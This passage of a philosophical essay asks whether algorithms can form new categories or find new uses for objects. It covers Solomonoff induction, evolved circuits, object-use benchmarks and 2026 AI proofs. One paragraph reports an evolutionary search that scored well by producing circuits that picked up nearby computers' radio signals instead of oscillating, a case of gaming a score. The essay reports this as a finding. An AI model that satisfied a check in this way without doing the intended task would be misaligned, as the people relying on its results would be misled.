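Smith extended the idea from islands to objects in general. In passages Corazzon collected in *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects*, Smith describes an object as a region of the world that somebody has successfully abstracted from the surrounding detail, with success depending on the person's project. When an amoeba splits, biologists don't need to decide whether one amoeba died and two were born, or whether the original survived alongside a new one. Smith owned an ancient redwood with clumps of shoots around its base, some of them 50 feet high, and thought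 that scientists neither knew nor cared how many trees it was. Smith also suggested that science may not be committed to objects at all, but admitted offering little defence of this.

The same passages include a warning about what Smith called an inscription error. Researchers who study machines can write their own categories into a system, read them back off it and mistake the result for a discovery.

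Smith still did not think that all descriptions are equally good. He wanted to keep what is right in the view that people shape what they describe, along with the realist's insistence that there is more to the world than people.

### A car for frying eggs

How we use a thing can change what we count as its parts, as well as where we draw its boundaries. Roli and colleagues take an example from Kauffman's work of the 1970s. Someone who regards a car as a means of transport divides it into an engine, wheels and other parts that work together to move it. Someone who regards it as a device for frying eggs treats the hot engine block as the hob and the wheels as a stand, and needs the heat that the cooling system was built to remove. Roli and colleagues conclude that there is no universal or unique way to divide a car into parts.

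That seems right, but the two divisions rest on the same facts. The engine block is equally hot for the driver and the cook, and an egg would not fry on the door handle for either of them. An engineer who knew the car's shape, materials and temperatures could work out that it would fry an egg, even if the engineer had no word for a hob. So the example shows that no list of parts is enough for every use, but a list of physical properties might still be enough to work out the uses.

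### Does the world have joints?

Realists about categories hold that some ways of dividing the world are better than others, regardless of what anyone wants. Their standard examples are natural kinds, groups whose members belong together because of what they are like. Sider imagines people whose word "lithium" covers all lithium except what lies in one region of Mars. What they say is true in their own language, but they separate things that are exactly alike. By contrast, whether the pope is a bachelor depends on whether "bachelor" means any unmarried man or only one who is eligible to marry, and neither meaning captures a deeper division than the other.

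David Lewis proposed that, of the endless properties a logician can construct, a few are natural, and these account for real resemblance. If he was right, the structure of the world determines how much each property should count toward similarity, which the ugly duckling theorem leaves open, and "green" is a better predicate than "grue" because green things really are more alike. Sider extends this idea from properties to logic. If even "there exists" has a privileged meaning that fits the world's structure, there may be a fact about whether Putnam's world contains three objects or seven.

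Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, recommends finding out which categories are privileged by searching for concepts and theories together, and trusting the concepts in the best combination. Physicists have found simple laws that predict a great deal using "mass" and "charge", while nobody has found such laws using the signs of the zodiac.

The philosopher Cian Dorr replied that one could replace "mass" throughout physics with "mass*", the seventeenth root of mass, and get a theory that looks just as simple. The new theory would include the false claim that a proton has about 1,836 times the mass* of an electron, when the true figure is about 1.6. But Dorr argued that Sider cannot use this fact against the new theory, because Sider's method is supposed to explain how people come to know such things. Sider answers that a single search can justify both the physical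 facts and the concepts, but concedes that the method is highly schematic. Sider also does not define a privileged concept and treats the notion as basic.

Even so, the success of physics is a good reason to accept some form of realism. If all categories were equally good, it would be very odd that mass and charge work so much better than star signs.

But this realism helps little with cups and puddles. The concepts that Sider considers fully privileged come from physics, logic and mathematics, and probably do not include even colours. Sider says that even if "Europe" just refers to a physical region, the choice of that region reflects history and politics. Islands and the parts of a car are more like Europe than like lithium. A realist can therefore agree that a kitchen robot's categories should depend on its job, and add that a robot whose categories ignored weight and temperature would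 do the job badly. Natural kinds also do not always settle how many things there are. Biologists can know exactly what makes something an amoeba without knowing whether the original amoeba survives when it splits in two.

### From many divisions to limited machines

If most everyday categories depend on purposes, and nobody can foresee every purpose, then no list of everyday categories fixed in advance will suit every purpose. This supports the thesis for hand-written ontologies, at least in open-ended situations. It doesn't count against an ontology with a narrow job, such as checking bills for car-glass repairs, because the purposes there are known.

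A fixed list of starting terms can still produce a huge number of categories. Five yes-or-no features can distinguish 32 types of case, and there are 2³², or more than four billion, ways to group some of those types into a category. A program can build these categories as they become useful, without anyone listing them beforehand, like the odd category made from "duckling" and "Tuesday" in the table of birds. The list fails only when no combination of its terms draws the distinction that somebody needs. For instance, if a map shows only coastlines, recombining its details won't reveal the hidden ridge.

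People also have a limited stock of concepts at any moment, and their maps and medical terminologies turn out to be wrong for some purposes. But they can notice when their concepts fail and change them. In Scientific American, Smith gives the example of a cup of coffee that seems to jump two inches into the air. Smith would first suspect a blink, a jostled desk or an earthquake, but allows that the whole way of registering the scene might need replacing.

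If the lack of one right way to divide the world ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it either. An argument against general intelligence in machines therefore also needs the premise that people can revise their categories in a way that machines cannot. Smith's version of this premise was that machines lack judgment, while Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm can never leave its original ontology. Both are claims about what machines can do, and neither follows from the examples of islands, ducklings and emeralds.

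These examples point to a more specific risk for the learned version. A neural network's categories come from its training data and the task its designers set, so purposes shape them from the start, but the purpose may later change. A network trained to count islands for a tourist map doesn't need to track underwater ridges, and a skipper who relied on it could run aground.

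## Can a program get beyond the categories it starts with?

A skipper who has run aground once can start to treat underwater ridges as a kind of obstacle, even if the chart has no symbol for them. Roli and colleagues argue that no computer program could do the equivalent, however much it learned. This is the most direct argument for the version of the thesis that covers every program, and if it were correct, no improvement in training could remove the limit.

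### The engine block and the coconut

Roli and colleagues treat any process that a universal Turing machine can run as an algorithm, even if it never stops. To write one, a programmer has to specify the data structures, their properties and the permitted operations, which make up the program's ontology. The program can produce new combinations of what the ontology contains, but nothing else. Roli and colleagues compare this to Lego. Even an endless supply of bricks fits together only in the ways the studs allow, whereas someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make pieces of any shape and join them anywhere.

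The next premise is that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinder bores, weigh down paper or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues claim only that the number of uses is indefinite, not that it is infinite. They also argue that one use can't be deduced from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so knowing that the block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you whether its corners can crack a coconut.

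Organisms find such uses anyway. Someone with a leaking ceiling can plug the hole with a cork wrapped in a waxy rag and hold it there with duct tape. Crows and chimpanzees improvise with tools too. Roli and colleagues conclude that some of what organisms do is not computable, and that organisms are therefore not Turing machines. They also conclude that algorithms cannot fully attain general intelligence, because it requires this kind of improvisation.

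They accept that a planning program could work out how to open the coconut if its ontology included the facts that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as a discovery, because the answer was already in the premises. But a person who had never seen anyone open a coconut this way would probably reason similarly, knowing that shells break on hard edges and noticing that the block has one. The examples of corks and crows don't show that anybody finds a new use without general knowledge of this kind.

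### Pixels or concepts?

The word "ontology" has two meanings in this argument, and a puzzle helps to separate them. The puzzle assigns a value to each string of digits, and the solution is to count the closed loops in the printed numerals. An 8 has two loops, and a 0, 6 or 9 has one, so 8096 has a value of 5. Roli and colleagues use the puzzle to show how people switch from algebra to shapes.

A program that receives 8096 as a number cannot count the loops, because the number has no shape, but a program that receives a picture of the numerals can do it in a few lines of code. It colours in the background from the edge of the picture and counts the separate white areas that remain. So whether loops lie outside a program's ontology depends on whether "ontology" refers to its concepts, such as numbers, or to its low-level data, such as pixels.

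Low-level data allow an enormous number of concepts. A 28-by-28 picture, a common size for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶. Just as five yes-or-no features allow 2³² categories, the pixels allow 2 to the power 2⁷⁸⁴. These include "contains two loops" and "still looks like a digit upside down". Each category is a function from pixels to yes or no, and a universal machine can compute every such function on a finite set of pictures.

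A program that represents Lego as whole bricks cannot cut a brick in half, but a program that represents the plastic as millions of tiny cubes can cut and join it almost anywhere.

Pixels also leave out information, like the map that showed only coastlines. If a hollow plastic copy of an engine block looks exactly like the real thing, no analysis of the picture will reveal which is heavier. A robot or a person would have to lift them to find out.

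A learner won't necessarily find a category just because a program can express it. There are at most 2ⁿ programs n bits long, so nearly all categories of pictures would need programs far too long for any physical machine to store. Useful categories such as "contains two loops" have short programs, but a learner still has to choose among the categories that fit its examples, and after a thousand labelled pictures, an astronomical number still fit. It has to prefer some to others, like Goodman's jewellers with their green emeralds. A network that learns to read digits may come to track loops because they help with that task, but tracking them wouldn't help a network that only learns to separate dark pictures from light ones.

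Roli and colleagues use "ontology" in both senses. In the example of the planning program, the ontology consists of concepts such as "breakable". They accept that nobody writes down a neural network's ontology, but argue that the algorithm and its training scenario define it implicitly. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) counts every correlation in a program's data, however subtle, as part of its "digital ontology".

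In this wide sense, no program ever leaves its ontology, but a robot with a camera and a force sensor also has "hard and sharp" in its ontology from the start. The claim would describe a serious limitation only in the narrow sense, where an ontology is a stock of ready-made concepts. In that sense, it is false of programs that build new concepts out of low-level data. In the wide sense, the claim applies just as well to people, since whatever a person notices depends on signals from their nerves and on what their brain does with them.

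### Does a program need a list of uses?

Suppose that nobody can list the uses of an engine block in advance. It doesn't follow that no program can find them. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, give the example of π. Nobody can write out all its digits, but π is computable because a procedure produces as many as anyone wants:

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

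Roli and colleagues could answer that π has an exact definition and "the uses of an engine block" does not. *The world is not a theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) argues for a similar reason that set theory cannot be applied to affordances. Even if that is right, a robot can look for a way to open a coconut without the set of all uses of all objects, as long as it can try things and recognise when the coconut is open.

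The main difficulty is how long this might take. Suppose a robot has ten possible movements, and opening the coconut takes six of them in the right order. There are a million sequences of that length, and at ten seconds each, trying them all takes about 116 days. If it takes twelve movements, trying them all takes more than 300,000 years. Roli and colleagues point out that a robot moving at random may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but has no way to tell that this matters more than the fact that the block can slide to the left. The robot may take several useful steps without any sign of progress, so they call the search "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

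This is a serious problem for engineers, but a task that takes 300,000 years is still computable. By contrast, no program can solve the halting problem in general, however long it runs. A robot that had learned that hard edges break shells would also need far fewer attempts, and researchers can test whether machines acquire and reuse such knowledge.

There may well be no program that can find every use of every object. For example, a computer can be used to run a given program until it stops, and Turing's proof implies that no general method can tell which programs will stop. But people can't find every use either, so the lack of a complete list of uses doesn't show that organisms are not Turing machines. To show that, Roli and colleagues need to identify a use that organisms find, or a pattern of successes they achieve, that no program could.

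Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call their version an incompleteness argument, after Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Roli and colleagues make the same comparison in an earlier paper, but add that arithmetic remains perfectly usable for most problems, that the statements it cannot prove rarely matter in practice, and that one can always extend a model to include a new case. If the comparison holds, the behaviour that programs miss might rarely matter either. Programs, like organisms, can also extend a model, since a program can construct the statement that Gödel's proof produces for a given system, add it as an axiom and repeat the process.

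### A learner that considers every program

Roli and colleagues extend their claim to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict its observations best. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the learner observes. They argue that an algorithm using this method to design engine blocks that work better as paperweights will never find out that the blocks also open coconuts, and that the necessary prior "could not be deduced, even in principle".

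That is true of an algorithm whose hypotheses are all about paperweights. But in the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff defined a prior that excludes no computable hypothesis. Write the observations so far as a string x of zeros and ones. Now consider every program p that makes a universal machine print something beginning with x, leaving out programs that merely add digits to the end of one already counted. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length |p|, and the weights are added up:

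M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Programs that predict a wrong digit drop out of the sum.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates everything the learner observes. Its output always matches the observations, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−1000). Whenever the learner gives the digit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less, M at least halves. The learner can therefore do this at most 1,000 times, even if the observations go on forever.

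Nobody has to give this learner a concept of hardness. If the shortest programs that predict what a robot sees and feels contain something equivalent to hardness, those programs come to dominate the learner's predictions. Given enough varied experience, the learner could then predict what would happen if the robot brought a coconut down on the corner of an engine block, and a planner could use that prediction. So Bayesian learning is not inherently confined to a short list of starting categories. The prior excludes only patterns that no program could generate, and Roli and colleagues would have to show that finding new uses for objects depends on such patterns.

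No computer can run Solomonoff's learner exactly. Calculating M would require knowing which programs ever print x, and the halting problem means that no program can determine this in every case. Computers can approximate M by running many candidate programs for a limited time, but this is far too slow for anything as complex as a kitchen.

No real program can match it on every computable sequence, either. Given any program that predicts the next digit, one can run it and write down the opposite of each prediction. A computer can generate the resulting sequence, yet the predictor is wrong at every step. This limit applies to every possible learning program, as the any-program version of the thesis requires. But each such sequence is built to defeat one particular predictor, and a different program can predict it perfectly. The same method would work equally well against a person whose guesses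 an opponent could foresee.

The choice of universal machine also matters, because it determines which programs are short. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes a related objection to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent on how well it achieves goals in a wide range of environments. The right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal on that measure. For Solomonoff's learner, a different machine can add the length of a translation program to the 1,000 bits in the example, which may be a lot. So even a learner that considers every hypothesis needs a starting point that suits its world in order to learn quickly.

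### How the authors answer their critics

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that programs often surprise their designers. They reply that surprise only shows the designers' limits. A chess program may play a move that nobody expected, but the move still follows from its code. This is true, but it makes novelty harder to define. If following from a program stops a move from counting as new, then a person's idea doesn't count as new if it follows from the state of their brain. Whether ideas do follow from brain states is part of the dispute.

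One objection is that future designs might overcome the limits. They reply that their argument covers only AI that runs on Turing machines, and they are open to alternatives such as robots built from living cells.

Roli and colleagues take most seriously the objection that people might be unable to tell a real agent from an algorithm that imitates one. In a San Francisco museum, for example, a dot of red light moves along the wall and seems to dodge visitors' hands. It works by simple feedback, but a visitor could mistake it for an agent. Roli and colleagues deny that they are making the same mistake about organisms, because their theory of agency also explains how living things maintain and repair themselves.

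This supports the view that organisms are real agents, but not the claim that their behaviour is uncomputable, because computability concerns only which outputs follow which inputs. If an algorithm could imitate an organism so well that no test would ever reveal a difference, it would also find new uses for engine blocks.

In the later paper, Jaeger calls general intelligence "extremely unlikely" within current AI. Jaeger grants that algorithms can simulate systems that produce themselves, but expects any such simulation to be incomplete. Jaeger borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. Organisms live in a large world, while a program is confined to the small world of its code, data and hardware, where nothing is hidden from it. Jaeger thinks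 a robot is also confined to a small world, because people built its sensors and the code that interprets them, whereas an organism grows its own.

But a robot can have access to all of its data and still lack full access to the room the data come from. Its camera misses whatever is behind the cupboard, and a shadow can mislead it. It is also unclear why growing one's own sensors should matter for forming categories. A person with a cochlear implant hears through a device that a company built, but can still learn to recognise a kind of sound that nobody has named.

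Jaeger also rejects the idea that every physical process is a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands agree that a steam engine's governor, which regulates its speed mechanically, doesn't calculate, but they point out that a computer can model things that aren't computers. They add that every proof of an undecidable process in physics relies on some infinity, such as unlimited precision, so nobody has shown that such a process exists in nature. They don't conclude that the mind is computable, and they recommend that researchers also study non-algorithmic explanations. The question remains open, but anyone whose argument depends on uncomputable processes in organisms has to provide evidence of them.

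### Does a program have to want the coconut?

Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms have this limitation because they cannot want anything. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself. Its enzymes help to make its membrane and more enzymes, and the membrane maintains the conditions the enzymes need. The cell dies if this stops, so some things are good for it and others bad. A program has nothing comparable at stake, since somebody can store it, delete it and reload it without harming it. On this view, nothing matters to a program, so nothing in its surroundings can be an opportunity or a threat to it.

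This is a separate argument from the one about ontologies. The robot in the example already has the goal of opening coconuts, and Roli and colleagues still expect it to fail. A kitchen hand told to open fifty coconuts also got the goal from someone else, but may well notice that the engine block in the yard could crack them. Bacteria have goals of their own in Jaeger's sense, but that doesn't enable them to represent coconuts.

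Goals influence which categories are worth learning, but an objective chosen by a designer can do this too. For example, a network can learn to track loops because they help it read digits. Roli and colleagues object that such objectives come from outside. This is a reason to doubt that the machine is autonomous, but it is no reason to doubt that it can learn a new category. If they are right that nothing matters to a machine, then strictly speaking it has no affordances. It could still discover what its owner needs to know, such as that an engine block can open coconuts.

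Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues connect goals to the frame problem. They conclude from the regress Dreyfus described that organisms must determine relevance in some non-algorithmic way. But Jaeger's example is a bacterium with evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. Such a mechanism responds directly to a chemical, so no regress starts, and a program can contain a similar mechanism. The bacterium's mechanism came from evolution rather than from an engineer or from training, but that doesn't explain how it works.

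### Would a machine doubt its own eyes?

Brian Cantwell Smith gives a different reason for thinking that machines are stuck with their categories. In his 2019 article in Scientific American, he distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the manipulation of representations, which both rule-based systems and neural networks do. Judgment also requires a system to care whether its representations are true of the world and to change them if they are not. A person with judgment who sees the coffee cup seem to jump into the air doubts their eyesight first and then, if necessary, their categories.

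A program can look for mistakes in its own vision using only calculation. Suppose a cup really leaps into the air once in a trillion glances, while a blink or a jolt makes one seem to leap once in a million. When a cup seems to leap, a mistake is then a million times more likely than a real leap. Robot navigation software commonly discards sensor readings that imply an impossible jump.

Doubting the categories themselves is harder, because a program can compare only the explanations it can produce. If its only hypotheses are blinks and earthquakes and the truth is neither, it will favour whichever is less bad. A designer can have the program check whether all its explanations predict poorly and, if they do, search for a new kind of model. In Solomonoff's scheme, a new set of categories is just another program. Nothing about reckoning rules out such a search in principle, though a practical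 system may search badly or fail to notice that it needs to.

The remaining part of judgment is caring. Smith held that a system must be vulnerable to real threats and must, in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, "give a damn". Otherwise it would not defer to reality when its representations were wrong. But the article doesn't explain why a system without feelings could not reliably check its representations against new evidence. It might do so because its training rewarded accurate predictions. Smith could reply that this is still reckoning, but the dispute would then be about what to call judgment rather than what machines can do.

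People also fall short of Smith's standard. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception of judgment highly idealised. Pamuk allows that it may be the right standard for intelligence, but finds its implications for when and how to use AI less clear than Smith suggests. A hospital choosing between a program and a tired doctor would want to know which detects more of its own mistakes.

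### Can anyone write the mathematics of a mind?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022) argue that general intelligence is impossible for machines for mathematical reasons. Their argument hardly concerns categories, but it would rule out the same machines. They claim that engineers could create human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. The brain is a complex system, they argue, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They conclude that general intelligence in machines is impossible in the same way as a perpetual motion machine, and they extend this even to the general abilities of crows.

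They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, one whose behaviour depends on its long history and does not settle into stable averages. Turbulent water is one of their simpler examples. They argue that even an approximate model of such a system fails, because its errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at one part in a million and doubles every second, then after 20 seconds it is as large as the quantity the model was meant to predict.

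Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that when Landgrebe and Smith say complex systems "cannot" be modelled well enough, they confuse nobody currently knowing how with no method ever being possible. Turing proved the second kind of impossibility for the halting problem by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They survey current mathematical methods and argue that better ones would take a discovery greater than the calculus, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as thinking it would never come. Rapaport notes that before the calculus was discovered, people could not have imagined it either.

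The perpetual motion machine is therefore a poor comparison. It would violate well-established laws of physics, while Landgrebe and Smith identify no law that an intelligent program would break.

Rapaport also questions whether a machine has to emulate a brain. An emulation reproduces the steps by which a system works, while a simulation may produce the same results by other steps. Most AI researchers want the results. Even an emulation would not have to predict what a particular brain will do. If a perfect copy of someone's brain received a slightly different jolt from the original, the two would soon be thinking about different things, but the copy would not become less intelligent. Similarly, a simulated atmosphere can contain realistic storms even if it gets the date of next month's storm wrong.

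Language models have also weakened the case. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately throughout any conversation. In 2023 Rapaport granted that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it said. Language models have improved a great deal since, and their designers built them without emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith still kept their core argument in the second edition of 2025.

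Rapaport's reply doesn't prove that general intelligence is computable, and he accepts that some aspects of thought may not be. But he argues that a model can be useful without being complete, and quotes a 1985 paper by Brian Cantwell Smith, which argues that every model leaves things out. Smith thinks we couldn't think otherwise, because anyone who took in the world in full detail would be too overwhelmed to act. A person who picks up a coconut and looks around for something hard ignores almost everything about the engine block, including what it is for.

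## Have machines found new uses, objects or ideas?

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, gave a real program a task comparable to that of the imaginary robot with the engine block. The program had to make a microchip tell two tones apart, and it succeeded by using physical properties of the chip that nobody had described to it.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring

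Thompson's chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on settings that a computer can load. He used a square of 10 by 10 cells with 18 one-bit settings each, so a string of 1,800 zeros and ones specified a whole circuit. The circuit had to produce a steady high voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and a steady low voltage for a 10-kilohertz tone, or the reverse. Thompson provided no clock, which would have made this easy. A signal crosses a cell in billionths of a second, far too fast to time a tone that repeats every thousandth of a second.

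The program, an evolutionary algorithm, began with 50 random strings. It loaded each into the chip, played the tones and scored how well the output separated them. Then it recombined the better strings, flipped a few bits and tested the next 50. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. Within 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the program found a circuit that separated the tones perfectly. It had tested at most 250,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

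Thompson found that fewer than 40 cells in this circuit mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well if he held them at a constant value. They presumably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The same settings also worked less well on a different part of the chip, or outside a temperature range of about 10 °C. An engineer's usual model, in which cells hold a 0 or a 1 and affect each other only through wires, leaves out all of these effects.

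Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported a stranger case in 2002. An evolutionary algorithm searched for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, by controlling a board of switches that could connect a few transistors in many ways. Some high-scoring circuits generated no signal of their own but amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which they picked up using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The score depended only on the output, so a receiver could score as well as an oscillator. These circuits were useless as oscillators because their output would stop once somebody switched the computers off.

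These experiments contradict one premise of the affordance argument. Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm "cannot find new causal properties of an object" beyond those already in its premises, and that giving the algorithm a body and sensors doesn't help. They illustrate this with Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms evolve. An organism in Avida can learn to live on a new nutrient only because the programmers made that nutrient a possible food when they set up the simulation. This is true of a simulation, which contains only what its code produces. But Thompson's program tested its circuits on real silicon, and neither the 1,800 settings nor the scoring rule specified electromagnetic coupling.

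The evolved radio is also relevant to Jaeger's claim that a robot is confined to a small world because people built its sensors, since the radio is a sensor that nobody built.

Roli and colleagues could reply that the chip's physics, which isn't an algorithm, produced the result. The evolved circuit isn't a program, by the reasoning that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands apply to a steam engine's governor. But a robot's arm isn't a program either, and Roli and colleagues explicitly include robots in their claim. A better reply is that Thompson's program received partial credit for every small improvement, whereas a coconut stays shut until the last step, so the earlier steps would receive no credit.

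The experiments do not show that a program can form a new category. Thompson's program stored strings and scores, and nothing in it stood for electromagnetic coupling. It could not have reported that the disconnected cells mattered or used that fact to design a different circuit. Thompson discovered that they mattered by testing them. These cases therefore do not refute the any-program version of the thesis as a claim about what programs can represent, but they do refute the stronger claim that programs cannot exploit unlisted properties.

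### Wine bottles and keys

Language models could do better here, because they were trained on a great deal of text about what objects are like and what people do with them. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander et al., 2023) tested an early generation of them on 1,683 household problems, such as using a wine bottle to roll something flat when there is no rolling pin. GPT-4 drafted each problem, added details that ruled out the obvious solution, and then added objects that were probably unhelpful. Human checkers judged 1,306 of the problems solvable, and 1,073 of these required an unconventional use of some object.

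People then graded GPT-4's answers to the solvable problems. GPT-4 gave an efficient solution in 18.9% of cases and an infeasible one, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks, in 37.5%. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65.1% of the time, while most models were correct 35% to 42% of the time.

GPT-4 fell furthest behind people on the unsolvable problems, because it kept proposing solutions to them. Roli and colleagues' argument would predict a gap elsewhere, so the result supports them less than it appears to. On average, GPT-4 was slightly better than the human participants at finding a solution that worked, though its solutions were often clumsy. Tian and colleagues suggest that functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual job, may have held people back. People did better with household problems and GPT-4 with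 gardening and fishing, which suggests that familiarity matters a lot for both.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *CreativityBench*, which requires more precise answers. They started with a list of about 3,800 household objects, divided into 26,000 parts, with 157,000 uses for the parts. For each task, they picked a use from the list, such as cutting tape with the sharp tip of a key, and described a situation that called for that use without mentioning it. They then added other objects as distractions. The model received a description of every object and part, and had to choose the right object, the right part and a way of using it.

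Across about 14,000 tasks, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but chose both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. Qwen3-32B, an open model, did best, with 62% and 26%. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 18%. When a model chose the right part, another model graded its explanation of how to use that part. On a scale of 1 to 5, the explanations averaged 3.0 for correctness. GPT-5.2 scored 3.9 and Qwen3-32B scored 2.6.

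The low scores are hard to interpret because GPT-5.2 wrote both the list of uses and the tasks, yet found its own listed answer less than a fifth of the time. Inventing a situation for a known use may be easier than finding the use from the situation. Many tasks may also have several good answers. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, the grader still gave its plan 4.3 out of 5 for feasibility, compared with 4.4 for its correct choices. The grader nearly always preferred the listed answer when it compared the two, but it had also seen a written justification for that answer.

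A benchmark of this kind cannot register an open-ended discovery, because a model that thought of an excellent use for an object meant as a distraction would score nothing. The benchmark measures how well a model retrieves and recombines facts about objects, and the models did worst on the uses that were rarest in the list. It also removes much of the work of noticing, since somebody has already written down that the tip of the key is sharp. In a variant where models had to ask for each object's description, GPT-5.2 dropped from 14% to 8% on a sample of the tasks. Most models answered after looking at only a few objects.

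The same group went on to test models with pictures in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). The models could inspect a scene, then single objects, then close-ups of their parts. Even the best models solved fewer than 25% of the 333 tasks. But when the group trained open models on examples that linked the attributes of parts to possible uses and showed how to search a scene, scores more than doubled in the best case. One would expect this if the limit lies in present training rather than in computation as such. The models in these tests, which include GPT-5.4, also predate the ones behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models find new uses for objects.

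### Dark rooms in mathematics

Roli and colleagues also cite mathematics, where one might most expect algorithms to suffice. They quote the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared searching for a proof of Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until one finds the light switch, then moving on to the next room. Each switch is an insight, they write, and "The insight itself is not algorithmic." They compare this to the robot's search for a way to open the coconut, which they say also requires several steps that cannot be deduced from one another.

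The same paper says that all proofs are deductive, which makes this position hard to defend. A program can list every string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof. If a statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. So nobody strictly needs a non-algorithmic insight to find a proof, although this search, like the robot's, would usually take far too long.

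On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its unreleased models had produced. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing. Records of the model's reasoning show that it spent much of its effort on verification, so it was not listing strings. Mathematicians can likewise often tell that they have found a key idea before they finish the whole proof.

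One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about colouring a map of towns joined by roads. Each town gets one of k colours, and each road has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, finding the colours is easy, because you can choose a colour for one town, follow the roads to work out the others, and start again with another colour if a rule fails. For maps on which the rules can't all hold, the conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a map on which 99% of the rules can hold from one on which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The same is true for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

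Proofs in this area usually encode each colour as a string of bits that a checker can test by reading only a few of them. The standard choice is the long code, which replaces a value with the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about it. In the table of birds, the eight answers in the cygnet's column are its long code, and any two columns differ in exactly half their entries. A noise test picks a question, alters it slightly and checks that the two answers agree, which they nearly always do if the string is the long code of some value.

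The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In text messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote on the night of the release that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was neither the long code nor a known shorter version of it, and she called it "some crazy recursive construction".

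This was her first impression of a paper that she also said was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. At that point, people had understood hardly any of the new proofs. But few people are better placed to judge whether a code in this area is unfamiliar. A program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, had also confirmed the result, so the strange code works. Moshkovitz asked another OpenAI model, Astra, what the noise test guarantees, and it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper.

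Other AI proofs look less inventive. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the model cleverly combined existing ideas from several fields but pioneered no new technique. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, quotes a mathematician who thought the same proof showed that AI can have original, ingenious ideas. This disagreement may well be only about how unusual a combination of existing ideas has to be to count as new.

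In August, Astra constructed a non-sofic group. A group is, roughly, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. It is sofic if shufflings of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, calls the example simple and easy to describe. The group is a new object, but it belongs to a category that people had defined long before.

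The most famous result may also rest largely on existing ideas. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* (2026), said the proof appears to draw on the full power of recent number theory. Because the proof is so long and has no version in ordinary language, people will need some time to find out whether it also contains new concepts.

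### Is a new definition a new category?

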